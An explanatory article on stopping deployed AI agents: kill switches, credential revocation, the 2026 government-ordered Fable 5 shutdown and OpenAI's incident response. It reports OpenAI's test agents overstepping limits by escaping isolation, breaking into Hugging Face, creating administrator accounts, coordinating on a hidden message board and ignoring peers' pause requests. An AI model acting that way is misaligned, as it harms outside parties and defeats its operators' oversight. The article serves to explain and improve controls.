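# Recalling and standing down deployed AI agents

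## What does it mean to recall or stand down AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. Standing agents down means stopping them while keeping the option to restart them. Recalling them means taking a deployed system, or one version of it, out of service wherever people use it. Both are harder than closing a chat window because agents run on many machines at once, have their own permissions and start work that continues without them. The subject drew wide attention in 2026, when agents escaped OpenAI's intended controls and compromised the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

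Suppose a chain of shops leaves its buying to several thousand agents. Each one watches the stock of certain goods, asks suppliers for quotes, places orders and pays invoices. Many have started sub-agents, which are agents that take over part of a job, such as comparing freight prices or chasing a late delivery. All the running copies of these agents and sub-agents make up the company's fleet. The company is the fleet's operator, which means it runs the agents and has the right to instruct them. The head of purchasing finds that a faulty price feed has caused the agents to order ten times too much, and she wants them all to stop.

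### What an agent needs to keep running

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. The system runs in a loop in which the scaffolding gives the model the task and what has happened so far, the model outputs an action to take, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model for the next round. Running the trained model to get each output is called inference.

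A purchasing agent needs a model, a host machine to run its loop, tools such as a connection to a supplier's ordering system, and credentials for those tools. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* separates the agent, which is a configuration of model, prompt, tools and guardrails, from the environment in which it runs. A running instance is a "session", and a customer can start any number of sessions from one configuration. A company may therefore have far more agents running than it has on record.

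A credential is a key, token or certificate that lets an agent use a service. Cancelling one before it expires is called revocation. South (2025) separates two checks in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online identity. One is whether the agent software is what it claims to be, and the other is whether a human user really delegated the permission. South found that an agent's actions often can't be distinguished from those of the person it serves. If a purchasing agent logs in with a buyer's own password, a supplier can hardly shut out the agent without shutting out the buyer. When agents hand tasks to sub-agents, each handover can lengthen the chain of permissions, and South found no clear mechanism for narrowing those permissions along the way.

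A digital signature is a code attached to a message that only the holder of a secret key could have produced, and that others can check with a matching public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests to websites this way so that a site can confirm where a request came from. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found no other that did so. The same technique can let an agent's software check who sent an instruction to stop. However, a valid signature identifies the key and doesn't show whether the person using it had the right to do so.

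### Who hosts the model

Who can take these things away depends on where the model and the loop run. A provider, the company that hosts the model, may run the whole agent. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service in which Anthropic supplies the model and the loop, stores the session's history and files on its servers, and lets the customer interrupt a session while it runs. If the chain of shops bought its agents this way, both it and the provider would be able to control them directly. The customer can also choose to run the agent's commands on its own machines, which divides control between the two companies.

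Other businesses write their own loop and rent only the model, sending it a request whenever the agent needs its next step. The provider can refuse those requests, which leaves the loop with no new output to act on. But the provider does not control the program in the company's computer room or the supplier logins stored there. Some agents can also get inference from more than one provider. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents they studied relied mainly on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, and that nine explicitly let users choose among providers.

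The company might instead build its agents on downloaded weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which some developers publish for anyone to copy. It then runs the model itself, so no provider can cut an agent off. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Beyond the binary*, concludes that such models "cannot be contained" once released. That is true for the developer, which cannot recall the copies, but the company can still turn off its own servers if it knows which ones they are.

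### Five things that "stop" can mean

The head of purchasing has asked for a stop, and her staff could take the request in at least five ways.

| Meaning | What changes for the purchasing agents | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Accept no new work | They finish the orders in hand and take on no more | Purchases already under way go through |
| Pause | They hold their place, ready to resume | Suppliers ship what the agents ordered earlier |
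| End the process | The program on the host machine exits | Queued jobs, scheduled runs and remote sub-agents carry on |
| Lose authority | Services refuse the agents' credentials | The program keeps running, and services complete requests they had accepted |
| Retire the version | The company removes that version from use everywhere | Copies outside the company's reach keep working |

A pause suits a fault that engineers can fix within hours. Sessions on Anthropic's managed service, for example, resume cleanly because the provider keeps their history and files. Retirement makes sense when the fault lies in the version itself. With the price feed, letting the agents finish their current orders would be the worst of the five options, because those orders are the problem.

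Of the 30 agent products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four products that act autonomously did not: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. The survey relied on public documents and ran no tests, so some products may have stop options that it missed. Documentation is also weak evidence that a stop option works. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents and found none whose pause, cancel and timeout functions all guaranteed what their names imply.

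An agent's work can continue even after every shutdown control has worked. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, construct a case much like the purchasing fleet. Before the shutdown, an agent's work leaves a reservation with an outside service and a message in a durable queue, a list of jobs that outlasts the program that wrote it. The controller then gets a successful reply to its cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. All three observations are accurate, but the queue has already accepted the message, and a remote worker can still turn the reservation into a purchase. Cutting off everything the agent ever touched is not a solution, because it could also disrupt legitimate work. The same worker may be serving another department under a separate and valid permission.

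*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a contractual "kill switch", treats the loss of authority as the central part of recalling an agent. Under its scheme, the instrument of revocation determines the legal status of what the agent did before and of anything it attempts afterwards, whichever technical control stopped it. Revocation also invalidates every credential derived from the revoked one, including those of sub-agents. Zhu and Wang point out, however, that standard token revocation cancels the token it names, and that derived credentials or work already accepted may survive it. A company can achieve the wider effect only if it issued its credentials so that revoking one also revokes those derived from it. Otherwise, a sub-agent could have no legal authority and still hold a working login.

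### Recall and withdrawal in EU law

The EU AI Act defines both recall and withdrawal. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a recall is any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, once the system is available to deployers. Deployers are the organisations and people who use a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but an annotated *Article 3* marks no change to either definition.

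If the maker of the agents in the purchasing fleet withdrew them, other shops could no longer buy the product, but the several thousand copies already at work would keep ordering. A recall targets those copies. Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so a measure can legally be a recall even while some copies keep running. The phrase "disabling the use" also does not require permanence, and on a plain reading it could cover a temporary stand-down.

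The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider is not necessarily the company that hosts the model. "Operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, a far wider group than the businesses that run fleets of agents.

### Four conditions of a successful stand-down

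Suppose the company decides to pause its agents and sends a stop order, a message telling them to stop work. The order has to reach the agents, they have to believe and obey it, and somebody has to confirm that they stopped.

To deliver a recall or stand-down order, a company must know where its agents are. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a registration record for each agent, with its owner, its permitted tools and its right to create sub-agents. A company without such records would know that its list of agents to contact was incomplete. A sub-agent on a freight company's server, or one cut off from the network for an hour, may never receive the order.

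Belief here means only that the agent, or the software around it, treats the order as genuine. A purchasing agent reads messages from suppliers, and anyone could send it one telling it to stop. If the software accepts every such message, a stranger can halt the purchasing and leave the shops' shelves empty, but if it demands too much proof, it may reject a real order when the agent needs to be stopped.

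An agent may fail to obey a stop order because of the model, whose output may favour finishing the task, or because of the surrounding software, as in Khan's tests. The usual concern is partial compliance, in which some agents stop and the rest continue. An order that works on 99.9 per cent of a fleet of 4,000 agents leaves four still buying, and any of them may be able to start new sub-agents.

Confirmation is the condition that an operator in a hurry is most likely to skip. Zhu and Wang allow three answers to whether the work under a given permission has ended: yes, no, or unknown. Under their rules, a timeout never changes "unknown" to "yes". The head of purchasing can at least inspect her own servers, but a government or rival company that wants the same assurance about someone else's fleet starts with much less information.

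### The dispute over the word "switch"

A kill switch, in the broad sense, is any mechanism that stops a system from the outside, whether or not the system cooperates. It doesn't depend on the agent believing or obeying an order to stop, so it appeals to people who don't trust agents to do either. It still has to reach every agent, and someone still has to check that it worked.

Experts disagree about whether the term "kill switch" helps. Hall asked several of them about it in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, published by Scientific American in September 2026. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, compared the idea to a single switch that shuts off every machine in a factory, and called the AI version more "an aspiration than a reality". Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, was less troubled. He said a cut-off at a single site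 is "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable. He thought a worldwide cut-off would be almost impossible, but that local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far.

Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, preferred to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and argued that these actions are useless to a company that has not set policies in advance. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected to the switch metaphor itself, calling it "reductive" because so many connected technologies are involved.

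Much of this is a difference of scale. Vermeer is talking about a cable in one building and Baker about the whole web of systems, so both can be right. Nitzberg sketched a mechanism in which each data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. This is a lease, a permission that lapses unless someone renews it, so no one would have to pull a lever to stop the chips.

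The way companies and lawmakers use the term supports Baker's complaint. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. The security firm CrowdStrike introduced an "AI Kill Switch" in November 2026 that controls access to models. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require frontier AI companies to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" advanced models. The German broadcaster DW explained that the term covers different types and levels of control and involves no physical switch. If the head of purchasing bought either product, she would still have to ask which of the things her agents need it cuts off, and for how many agents.

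She would also have to be willing to use it. Nitzberg told Hall the trouble is that people are involved, and they may have to decide before they have all the facts. Vermeer doubted that companies would shut a system down even if they had a simple switch, since doing so would lose them business and help their competitors.

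## What happened when AI systems had to be stopped in 2026?

Two events in the summer of 2026 bear on Vermeer's doubt that a company would shut down its own system. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its newest models, and the company complied the same evening, although it thought the order was mistaken. OpenAI's staff had several warnings about a group of test agents in June and July. They looked into one of the warnings at the end of June and let the agents continue.

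### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic had to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees.

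The order did not cover Americans, but they lost the models too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this happened because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Agents make it even harder to sort users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls can extend to companies whose internal tools or autonomous agents send requests to a restricted model, if foreign staff or contractors use those tools even indirectly. If the shops' purchasing agents had run on Fable 5, one working for an American buyer and one working for a Canadian buyer might have sent requests under the same company credential, leaving Anthropic unable to tell them apart.

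Anthropic pulled both models "within hours", according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which called the practical effect "a global kill switch". Access had already gone when Fortune reported the news at 12:25 on Saturday morning in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), so the shutdown took about seven hours at most. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

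Anthropic cut off only inference, so a customer could keep an agent going by switching it to another model, with some loss of quality. A post on the technology site ServeTheHome described a software development workflow that the shutdown "stopped in its tracks". Fable 5 had been making solid progress on it, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate. A developer can resume that sort of work later, but an agent that had reserved goods and not yet paid for them would have left a supplier waiting. The order took effect immediately, so nobody had time to finish such jobs first.

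The two sides disagreed about whether the shutdown was necessary. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described this as a grave weakness. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the weakness was not unique to Fable 5, because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. If Sacks is right about the earlier request, his account fits Vermeer's prediction well, because the company refused a voluntary shutdown and then carried out a compulsory one, probably under export control law, within hours.

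Access came back in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. On 1 July, 19 days after the letter, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own products. It promised customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud only that their access would follow as quickly as possible. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

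Fable 5 also returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique that Amazon had reported. The classifier blocks it in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and those go to Opus 4.8 instead. A different model could therefore handle some of the steps of an agent that resumed work on 1 July. In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic had objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The stop had no end date, so it looked like a recall at the time, but it turned out to be a stand-down.

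### OpenAI's test agents

In July, OpenAI had to stop agents that it was running internally on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. The agents got around the controls that should have isolated them, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for a way to pass the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public but which OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

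OpenAI had signs of trouble long before that. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the security response in July did not know how significant this was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and that the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The link to ExploitGym may have reassured them, because people expect a hacking test to produce activity that looks like hacking.

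Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and blocked the weakness they had found. As a side effect, the rebuild wiped the messages the agents had been leaving for one another. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

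The clean-up had only a brief effect, because the responders repaired a damaged service and then allowed the same kind of test to start again. Wijk and colleagues date the first runs in their sample to about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI's timeline shows agents back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. By that afternoon the agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI says it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containment.

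The agents' intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. On 13 July Hugging Face locked them out of its systems and asked Modal, a cloud computing company, to shut them out of a customer's workspace they were using as a base. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it suspected an AI agent acting on its own, NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

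Hugging Face had ended the agents' access, but they were still running on OpenAI's machines, and from 13 to 19 July agents pushed further into OpenAI's research network. A monitoring tool raised the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of a research cluster, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account, which the responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning.

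On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. It warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials, so the old ones no longer worked. The match suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part the next day. Hugging Face had cut off the intruder a week before it learned who the operator was.

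### Reaching everything that had to stop

Delivering the instruction to stop Fable 5 was the easy part in June, because the government had to reach only one company. Anthropic didn't need a list of the agents that used the model because, as Rozenshtein notes, its weights never leave the company's servers. Intermediaries had to act as well. Devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that Vercel, which passes developers' requests to models from various companies, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it didn't know if or when access would return.

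The government had asked for a cut-off by nationality, but Anthropic could deliver only a broader cut-off by model that evening. Rozenshtein points out that this breadth carries a further risk, because a control that covers foreign employees can take a model away from some of the researchers needed to fix it.

OpenAI was in a stronger position in principle, because it both operated the agents and provided their model. It could have refused them inference, much as Anthropic did with its customers. Instead, on 19 July it started by stopping the test's active runs, and then blocked new ones. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the research model and models derived from it.

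Much of what the agents had made remained after their runs were ended. In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods (groups of running software containers) that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts, and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. None of these is an agent, but each could have helped a later one. The day before, agents running on a different internal model had found material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. A stop order addressed only to the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have missed the agents running on the other model.

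Hugging Face had the fewest ways to stop the agents. It did not run them, supply their model or know whose they were, so it could not order a stop. It could only close its own systems and ask Modal to do the same, but that was enough for its own protection.

### "Hold" and "pause" among the agents

Anthropic stopped answering requests and OpenAI ended the runs, so neither shutdown depended on an agent believing or obeying anything. An agent stopped this way may not realize that somebody has stopped it. On 13 July, after Hugging Face had closed its systems, one agent correctly told the others that a credential was now invalid. Another received an error message, thought the service was overloaded, and planned to wait for it to recover.

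The incident does, however, provide evidence of how agents treat other agents' requests to stop. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual runs. Roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over their improvised message board. The agents had adopted conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting one another's work.

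Some agents honoured these holds. OpenAI describes an agent that asked the rest of the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy data out of Hugging Face. Others wrote in their reasoning that they should respect the hold and wait for a "GO", and they did. Wijk and colleagues found an agent that decided to keep to a hold even though it had noted that many others were violating it. They also describe an agent that considered emailing the owner of a private dataset from a compromised account and asked its peers for consent. A peer vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, and the first agent accepted the veto.

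Other agents carried on regardless. One agent complained that those whose output was blocking its queue had "ignored our pause requests". Another proposed a risky step, gave its peers about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied. In another case, an agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and a peer then pressed it to continue by posting "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

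The agents also could not be sure who had sent a message, because anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it had not intended. Agents then began to sign their messages, and by the end of that day at least 19 had published keys and together sent 429 signed messages. Nothing connected these keys to anyone with the authority to give orders. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

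These examples cannot be used to estimate how often agents comply. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for much of the analysis, and the investigators sometimes caught the agents' mistakes only later. The requests also came from peers rather than an operator, and most served a shared project, so pausing often helped an agent achieve its own goal. Obeying an order to abandon the task would have required the agent to give up far more.

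### Checking that the agents had stopped

Anyone with an account could test the June shutdown by sending Fable 5 a request. According to devtake, the programmer Simon Willison did this during the shutdown and logged a last successful reply before the service began returning a "not found" error. Willison (2026) called the order "nuts" on his blog. His test was good evidence about the public service, but it could not show whether Anthropic's foreign employees had also lost internal access, as the order required. To confirm that, the government would have had to take Anthropic's word or inspect its systems.

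Although OpenAI owned the machines, held the logs and had brought in outside experts, it was slow to find everything. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models was shut down, and the company had locked away the weights. On 29 July, OpenAI discovered that another checkpoint, a saved version of a model, from the same family was still in use, and shut it down. The checkpoint had little traffic, which may be why nobody had spotted it.

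A day earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype behind the incident. The announcement may well have been accurate, since it covered one model and the checkpoint was a different model in the same family. But a customer or regulator who took it to mean that the whole family was offline would have been wrong.

A sudden drop in activity is even weaker evidence that an attack is over. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI-assisted analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues never established the cause, though they suspected that some outside process had killed the runs. The remaining agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems and took copies of its source code early on 13 July, but an observer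 watching only the message board might have concluded after the stoppage that the attack had ended.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what its staff should do when they are unsure. Its technical report describes AI monitors that check the models' written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to bypass security. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, agents could continue for an hour after the first sign.

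Under the new rule, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The rule would also have made a difference on 19 July if the 12:03 alert had paged the teams at once. They would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, before the agents took over the research cluster and created the administrator account.

However, OpenAI presents the rule as part of its system for monitoring the models' reasoning, while the alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from cybersecurity tools. The company says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate in hindsight, knowing what the warning signs looked like, and new kinds of misbehaviour could be harder to recognise.

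Responders may also hesitate or fail to answer a page. OpenAI is working on a system that would terminate an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. Somewhat like a lease, the agents' permission to run would end if nobody acted. The company is also building a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the organisation by type of workload, agent or test. In July its responders had to find much of this activity piece by piece.

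OpenAI's early July pause ended after about two days, before most of the damage occurred. The company's planned response procedure therefore specifies who may approve a restart as well as who may order a stop. In the weeks after the incident, OpenAI did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cybersecurity tests to run again.

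## Where can a running agent be cut off?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic refused to run inference, OpenAI ended its agents' runs and revoked their credentials, and Hugging Face closed its own systems. Each company used the controls it happened to have. The head of purchasing could cut off her agents at any of four places without needing them to obey.

| Where | Who holds the control | What stops at once | What continues | What may remain half done |
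|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | The provider, or the operator through its own gateway | The agent's next decision | The program, its logins and any tool call it has already sent | Goods that the agent reserved but did not pay for |
| Credentials | Whoever issues them, and the services that accept them | New logins | Requests that a service accepted earlier | An order that the agent can no longer correct |
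| Host process | Whoever runs the machine | The loop on that machine | Queued jobs and remote sub-agents | Work that only the program's memory had on record |
| Gateway to tools and networks | The gateway's administrator | New calls through that gateway | The model, and calls that take another route | A purchase with some steps done and the rest refused |

### Refusing inference

The effect of refusing inference depends on when the refusal comes. If the model has just output an instruction to order 600 crates of oranges, the agent's software will still place the order, because that requires no further inference. The agent then stalls before the next step, which might have been to check the quantity. Depending on how its developers wrote it, the software may then exit, keep retrying or send the request to another provider.

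An operator can cut its own agents off from their models if it routes their requests through a gateway, which can forward or block them. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch went on sale on 3 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), it blocks an agent's access to models at CrowdStrike's gateway or a connected one from another company. CrowdStrike also planned to let customers end the agent's process on the machine where it runs, but had not set a date.

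The company's marketing goes further. On a product page, CrowdStrike (2026) claims that the switch terminates malicious agents "in real time" and prevents them from running again anywhere in the organisation, though a notice at the bottom warns that the page may discuss unreleased features. The press release, which Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes, also describes a defender terminating the agent where it runs. A customer who relied on the page or the press release in early November could have expected a control that did not yet exist.

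MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch also blocks agents' access to models. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a procedure in which software flags suspicious traffic, and a person reviews it and decides whether to quarantine the agent. The switch then blocks a quarantined agent at every "model proxy", or relay to a model, that has the switch installed. Administrators have to install it on each proxy separately, and it works only on gateways that customers manage themselves.

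MuleSoft claims more in its marketing than in its manual. In a blog post, it claims that quarantine blocks an agent at every proxy at once and that neighbouring agents will refuse its requests. The manual describes only a block on the agent's identity at the proxies, which would leave a supplier login stored elsewhere intact. It does not mention the block on credentials that Axios reported. The switch reads the agent's identity from its login token, so it can stop one agent alone only if each agent has its own identity. Twelve purchasing agents that shared an identity would all stop together.

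MuleSoft also claims that restoring an agent returns it to its exact previous state, with no data to repair. Even if that is true of the agent, the supplier may have sold the reserved goods to someone else in the meantime. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called a kill switch an "emergency brake, not a rewind button", in remarks that Slashdot reproduced. A kill switch may not undo messages an agent has sent or transactions it has begun.

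### Revoking credentials

Many agents log in once and receive a token, a temporary pass that they show with each request. To cut off such an agent, the issuer has to stop giving it new tokens, and services have to stop accepting the ones it already holds.

Okta, which sells identity-management software, has a kill switch for AI agents that by itself only stops them from getting new tokens. To use it, an administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. Existing tokens keep working until they expire unless the administrator revokes them too. The switch has no automatic triggers, though Okta says it plans to add them. It advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for their staff. Disabling the authorization server would presumably also cut off any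 other agents that get their tokens from it.

A smaller product, documented in GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, has the same gap as Okta. The manual describes a reversible suspension and a revocation called a "permanent kill switch", but after either one, the agent's existing tokens remain valid until they expire.

Even an explicit revocation may not stop a service from accepting a token. A service can check a token without contacting the issuer, by confirming the issuer's digital signature and the expiry time. This is fast and works while the issuer is offline, but a service that checks nothing else will accept a revoked token until it expires.

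Suppose tokens in the purchasing fleet last 60 minutes and one agent gets a new token at 10:00. At 10:05 the head of purchasing has the token revoked and bars the agent from getting another. A supplier's ordering service checks only the signature and expiry time, so it accepts the token until 11:00. If the agent places one order every five minutes, it can place eleven more in the remaining 55 minutes.

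The time an agent has left is its token's lifetime minus the token's age at revocation. If 4,000 agents had renewed their tokens evenly over the previous hour, they would have 30 minutes left on average. Half of them could still order at 10:35, and together they would place about 24,000 orders after the revocation.

Five-minute tokens would reduce that to about 2,000 orders, but the fleet would have to renew them 48,000 times an hour instead of 4,000. If the issuing service failed, every purchasing agent would lose access within five minutes. The supplier could instead check each token with the issuer as it arrives. Revocation would then take effect at the next request, but no agent could order anything while the issuer was offline.

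Replacing a key also doesn't necessarily cut off the software that used it. MuleSoft claims that when a customer changes a key in its central store, every program that uses the key gets the new one on its next call. This would stop a thief who had copied the old key, but a faulty purchasing agent that still had permission to fetch keys would receive the new one.

### Ending the process

Whoever administers the host machine can end the agent's program. The loop stops wherever it is, and the program may have no chance to record which orders it had sent. If the agent runs on a provider's machines, the operator has to ask the provider to end the program. Microsoft's *Stop a session* documents such a request for agents that Microsoft hosts. The customer names one agent and one of its sessions, and a successful request returns only a confirmation, with no account of unfinished work. To stop a fleet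 this way, an operator would need the identifier of every session.

Ending the process also leaves in place whatever started it. Many agents have triggers that start them automatically, such as stock falling below a set level. According to Notion's *Update agent status*, when an administrator disables an agent on that platform, the agent pauses if it is running and its triggers stop firing.

ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a feature with a much narrower purpose. The feature detects triggers that fire repeatedly on the same records and can disable them automatically once they pass a threshold. ServiceNow presents it as a way to avoid paying for useless activity. It might catch a purchasing agent that kept reopening the same order, but it would probably miss one that placed a single disastrous order.

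A control that runs on the same machine as the agent is only as reliable as that machine. Kaushik similarly said that a kill switch's effectiveness depends partly on whether anyone has compromised the security infrastructure. The Open Agent Safety Platform, which the chip maker NVIDIA announced on 28 September 2026, puts part of the control on separate hardware. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the platform confines each agent to a sandbox that the kernel, the core of the operating system, isolates from the rest of the machine. If an agent tries to leave the sandbox, the platform can use the separate hardware to quarantine it.

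NVIDIA also offers OpenShell, open-source software for running agents in sandboxes. Digital Watch's *NVIDIA introduces infrastructure-level security model for autonomous AI agents* reports NVIDIA's claim that OpenShell applies its security controls in the infrastructure rather than in the model or the application. If that works as NVIDIA describes, persuading the model to misbehave would not by itself loosen the controls. But a sandbox restrains only the agents inside it, so it would not restrain a sub-agent running on a freight company's server.

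MuleSoft and NVIDIA use "quarantine" differently. A quarantined agent at MuleSoft loses access to its models, while NVIDIA's platform quarantines an agent that tries to get out of its sandbox. An operator comparing the two would need to ask what a quarantined agent can still do in each.

### Blocking tools and networks

A gateway can also sit between an agent and its tools. PolicyLayer, a company that sells one, claims that customers can stop an agent by giving it a policy that denies every call. The gateway checks the policy before each tool call, so the next call fails. PolicyLayer acknowledges that calls the gateway has already forwarded to a server "cannot be stopped".

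After the gateway blocks an agent's action, the model keeps running and may use up paid inference while it tries other ways to finish the job. The gateway can also interrupt a purchase partway through. If it lets an agent reserve oranges and then refuses the payment, the supplier holds the oranges for a buyer who will not pay.

A gateway can't stop traffic that takes another route, so companies also block agents at the network. An outside party can do this too, as Hugging Face did when it locked the agents out of its systems. But once a call has gone through, the sender can only ask the receiver to abandon it.

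### What a "cancel" message promises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to tools. The agent's side of the connection is the client and the tool's side is the server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a client cancels a request by sending the request's identifier and, optionally, a reason. *Cancellation* strongly recommends, but does not require, that the server then stop work, free the resources it was using and send no response. The server may ignore the message if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it.

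The client gets little information about which of these happened, because a server should send nothing whether it stops or does not recognise the request. If a result arrives late, the client should ignore it. That is sensible for a web search, but in the purchasing fleet the ignored result could be the confirmation of an order.

How a client cancels a request depends on how it connects to the tool. If the client runs the tool as a local program, it has to send an explicit cancellation message. Over the web, closing the connection is enough, because the server must treat a disconnection as a cancellation. Ending a purchasing agent's process would therefore also signal servers to cancel any web requests it had open. An accidental disconnection would do the same, even if everyone wanted the order to go through.

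For longer jobs, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension lets a server reply to a request with a task identifier and complete the work later. The client can't choose whether it gets a task or an immediate result. To request cancellation, the client sends the identifier back. The server must acknowledge the message but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" afterwards and may finish normally.

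The extension lets a client delete its records of a task as soon as it has requested cancellation. To confirm the cancellation, an operator would have to keep the task's identifier and check the task's status until it changed. The extension has functions to look up, update and cancel a task by its identifier, but none to list tasks. If the agent's program held the only copy of the identifier and somebody ended the program, the operator would have no way to specify which task to cancel.

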